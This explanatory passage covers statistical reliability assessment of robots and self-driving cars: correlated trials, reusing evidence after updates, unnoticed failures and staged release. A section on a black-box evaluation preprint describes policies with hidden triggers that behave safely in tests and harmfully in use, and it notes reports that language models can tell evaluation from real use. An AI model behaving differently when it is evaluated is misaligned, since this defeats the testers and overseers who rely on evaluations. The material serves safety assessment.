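Sometimes the tester knows only that the new conditions are probably easier. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven through a winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car fails no more often in summer. By their calculation, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace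 about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter scenarios accumulate, because they cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether the car fails more often in summer.

### Trials that share a cause

Robot trials often come in batches. If a tester runs 50 deliveries in one day, they share the same floor, light and battery, and whatever makes one of them fail makes the others more likely to fail too. With m trials per batch and a correlation of ρ between outcomes in the same batch, the variance of the measured failure rate is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as large as with independent trials. So n trials are only as precise as

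n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 20 batches of 50 and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000/5.9, or about 170. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to the reduced number.

| Batches | Trials per batch | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials | Approximate 95% limit after no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 714 | 0.4% |
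| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 170 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 196 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 200 | 1.5% |

Running a hundred times as many trials on the same 20 days adds the equivalent of only 30 independent trials. No number of trials on those days can be equivalent to more than 20/0.1 = 200 independent ones. Spreading the original 1,000 trials over 200 days would help far more.

The formula describes the precision of an estimate, so applying the rule of three to it gives only a rough guide. A more concrete case gives a similar answer. Suppose the robot never collides on a dry day but collides in one delivery out of ten on a wet day, which gives a correlation of slightly under 0.1. Fifty deliveries on a wet day would almost certainly include a collision, so if the robot had no collisions, all 20 days were probably dry. The tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14%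 of days are wet, which puts the failure probability below 1.4%.

The assessor rarely knows the correlation between tests and cannot estimate it from a record without failures. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) therefore extends the conservative Bayesian method to cover this uncertainty. The assessor also states how confident they are that the tests are independent and how likely positive or negative correlation is, and the method again uses the least favourable prior.

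Some systems come close to independence by design. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that a reactor protection system normally resets after each shutdown, so its software starts from the same state each time. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, accept that treating car journeys as independent is a tolerable approximation if accidents are rare. But conditions can drift during a series of tests. Vincent and colleagues give the example of robot trials that continue through sunset, so the light changes from one run to the next.

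### After an update

Developers often retrain a policy after testing it. Retraining can change any of the network's weights, so the earlier trials tested a different policy. To count those trials as evidence for the new version, a tester has to argue that it is no worse than the old one.

Regulators accept this kind of argument in several fields. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that French railway law requires changes to leave safety "at least equivalent", and that American rules simplify approval for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) includes "proven in use" claims among similar arguments.

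Littlewood and colleagues calculated how much confidence such a belief can justify. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The 1% and 10% doubts might not overlap, so the assessor can be only 89% sure that both beliefs are right. In the worst case, the remaining 11% is the probability that the new system always fails. The table shows the highest expected failure probability consistent with the two beliefs after a series of passed tests.

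| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The first ten passes help a lot because they make the worst systems very unlikely. But no number of passes can bring the result below 0.1%, because the least favourable prior puts 89% of the probability at a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. After 10,000 passes, the tester would do better to ignore the evidence from the old version, since the rule of three alone gives a 95% limit of 0.03%. That evidence is most useful when there are few trials of the new version.

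The worst case can fall further if the assessor has some confidence that the old system never fails. If that confidence is 50%, 10,000 passes lower the expected failure probability to 0.0037%. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) also starts from prior confidence that a system is free of faults. Few engineers could justify much confidence of this kind in a neural network.

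Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the assessor's beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the old robot's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. If the same is true of the new robot, 100 passes in 100 tests practically rule out 1 in 10, and the expected failure rate falls to about 0.01%. Now suppose instead that the update would reduce a rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 and leave a rate of 1 in 10,000 unchanged. The new robot is still no worse than the old one, but if its failure rate is 1 in 100, it has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests. The expected failure rate after the passes is then 0.28%, about 27 times as high.

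Repeating old tests cannot show how often an updated policy fails. Suppose a robot had ten collisions in 1,000 random deliveries, and engineers retrained it until it passed all 1,000 when they repeated them. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, but after this retraining, its results on these deliveries no longer represent its results on others. When Kang and colleagues retrained their walking policy on known crashes, it failed slightly more often in random tests than before. Repeating the old tests can still show whether the repair worked and whether an old fault has returned.

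*Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* makes the same objection for ordinary software and proposes a cheaper alternative to starting again. The tester runs both versions on new random inputs and estimates

new failure rate = old failure rate + share that only the new version fails − share that only the old version fails.

If the old version failed 2% of the time, and in 1,000 new cases 12 fail only in the old version and 3 only in the new one, the new version's estimated failure rate is 2% + 0.3% − 1.2% = 1.1%. The tester has to check only the runs in which the two versions behave differently, which saves a lot of work if a repair changes little of the program's behaviour. But a retrained robot may take a slightly different path in almost every delivery, and then the tester has to check nearly all of them.

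### Failures that nobody notices

If the robot scrapes a shelf and no sensor records it, the tester counts a pass. Suppose the bump sensor registers 80% of collisions. The tests then measure only 80% of the failure probability, so after 1,000 apparent passes the upper limit on the total failure probability rises from 0.3% to 0.3%/0.8, or 0.375%. The tester can make this correction only if the sensor's detection rate is known. If the sensor never registers some kind of failure, the tester can't put a limit on how often it happens, however many tests appear to pass.

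In a reactor test, failures are easy to recognise because each simulated emergency should shut the reactor down. They are harder to recognise in a safety monitor that brakes when a car's planned path seems dangerous. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that if the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. To find out which, an analyst has to reconstruct from the recorded data what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers would have reacted. The answer depends on the model used for the reconstruction.

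Salako and Muhammad give an invented example in which a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", anywhere from none to all four could be missed dangers. The 95% upper limit on the rate of missed dangers would be 6 in 100,000 if none were and 18 in 100,000 if all four were. They find that claims based on such coarse records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the data conservatively. Their own calculations assume that the analysts label each recorded case correctly.

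### Behaviour that appears only in use

A policy can also respond to something that is rare in the tests and common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author preprint, analyses the extreme case of a policy with a hidden on–off state. The policy's outputs are harmful when the state is on and identical to those of a safe policy when it is off. The inputs that switch the state on, called triggers, make up at most a share ε of the test inputs and at least a share δ of the inputs in use.

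The hidden state can arise without deception. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. Srivastava also cites earlier reports that some language models can distinguish an evaluation from real use, but the preprint contains no measurements of its own.

Suppose a tester draws m random inputs and wants to estimate the average harm in use. Let L be the difference in average harm between inputs with and without a trigger. Srivastava's argument has three steps:

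1. With probability of at least (1 − ε)^m, the tests contain no trigger. The safe and the unsafe policy then produce identical results.
2. The harm in use differs between the two policies by at least δ × L. An estimate close to the truth for one policy is therefore wrong for the other, and whichever side of the midpoint the tester chooses, the error for the other policy is at least half the difference.
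3. If each policy is equally likely to be the one under test, the tester can do no better than guess, and is wrong half the time.

The expected error, for the less favourable of the two policies, is therefore at least

(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

If triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs and 1 in 10 inputs in use, and the policy fails on every trigger and nowhere else, then 1,000 tests leave an error of at least 0.025 × 0.905, or 2.3 percentage points. The tests would very probably contain no failure, and the rule of three would then give a limit of 0.3%, although the failure rate in use is 10%. Triggers are 1,000 times as common in use as in the tests, so B is at least 1,000 and the corrected limit is above 100%, which makes it useless.

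More random tests help as long as ε is above zero. If triggers make up 1 in 1,000 test inputs, 2,996 tests give a 95% chance of including at least one. But if the policy detects every test, ε is zero, and the minimum error in the example stays at 2.5 percentage points however many tests are run.

A tester might hope to do better by choosing each input in the light of earlier results. Srivastava therefore considers triggers scattered so randomly that every new input has the same chance ε of being one, however the tester chooses it. For such policies, the expected error in the worst case is at least

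(ε × L / 4) × (1 − m × ε).

With the same ε and 1,000 queries, the minimum is about 0.002 percentage points, a thousandth of the figure for random tests. It is so low because randomly scattered triggers are on average as rare in use as in testing, so they do little harm. A large risk can stay hidden only if use involves something the tester cannot reproduce. Srivastava also argues, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, that someone with secret information could trigger behaviour that no tester without it could find in a realistic amount of time.

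### Evidence from outside the tests

Srivastava's results are about the worst possible policies. The preprint acknowledges that they do not imply that ordinary trained models have such hidden states. In practice, triggers may leave traces, such as unusual clusters in the network's internal activity, and existing methods for finding planted triggers look for these traces. A tester who relies on these methods assumes that training did not produce a trigger without such traces, and passing more tests does not support that assumption.

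Instead of waiting for a trigger to cause harm, a tester may be able to detect the hidden state inside the network. Suppose a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, flags 90% of inputs with a trigger and 5% of the others. If it flags 13.5% of inputs in use, the estimated share of triggers is

(0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 10%.

By Srivastava's formula, about 1.4 million inputs from use and as many from testing are enough to estimate the average harm to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough, since the formula is conservative. The method assumes that the hidden state is either on or off and that the tester has a sample of inputs from real use, which testers usually lack before release. The tester must also know the probe's two error rates, and measuring how many triggers the probe catches requires some known triggers. The preprint's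 proof still includes a first attempt that Srivastava then corrects, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

The company can also restrict where the policy operates, which lowers B. Suppose 0.5% of the test deliveries were on wet floors but 20% of real ones will be. B is then 40, and 1,000 passes give a limit of 12%. If the robot detects 95% of wet floors and refuses to drive on them, only 1.2% of the remaining deliveries are on wet floors. B falls to about 2.5 and the limit to 0.7%. This assumes that the wet floors the sensor misses are no more dangerous than the ones it detects, and that refusing a delivery is itself safe. Restrictions are easier to enforce in some settings than others. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini contrast cars sold to the public with a self-moving crane in a factory or a driverless metro train, which do limited tasks in protected surroundings.

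Monitoring the policy in use provides data from the right distribution, but only after people have been exposed to the risk. Bishop and colleagues propose limiting that exposure by releasing a system in stages. The operator chooses an acceptable chance of an accident and calculates how much more the system can operate without exceeding it. Bishop and colleagues call this amount the confidence horizon, and each accident-free period extends it.

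A conservative Bayesian calculation illustrates this. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the warehouse robot will practically never collide, and have no firm view about the other 10%. After 1,000 deliveries without a collision, even the least favourable prior consistent with that belief gives a 97% chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of collisions. If the company accepts a 5% risk of a collision, it can allow about 3,000 deliveries after the first 1,000. A fleet three times as large would reach that limit in a third of the time. The calculation assumes that the policy and the conditions stay the same, that someone notices every collision, and that the engineers can justify the initial 90%.

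A monitor that stops the policy before an accident would reduce the exposure further. But Bishop and colleagues warn that nobody can estimate how well a monitor works separately from the vehicle it watches. A monitor that catches 99% of one robot's dangerous moves may catch few of another's, for example if the second robot fails mostly near people in dark clothing, whom the monitor's camera also misses.
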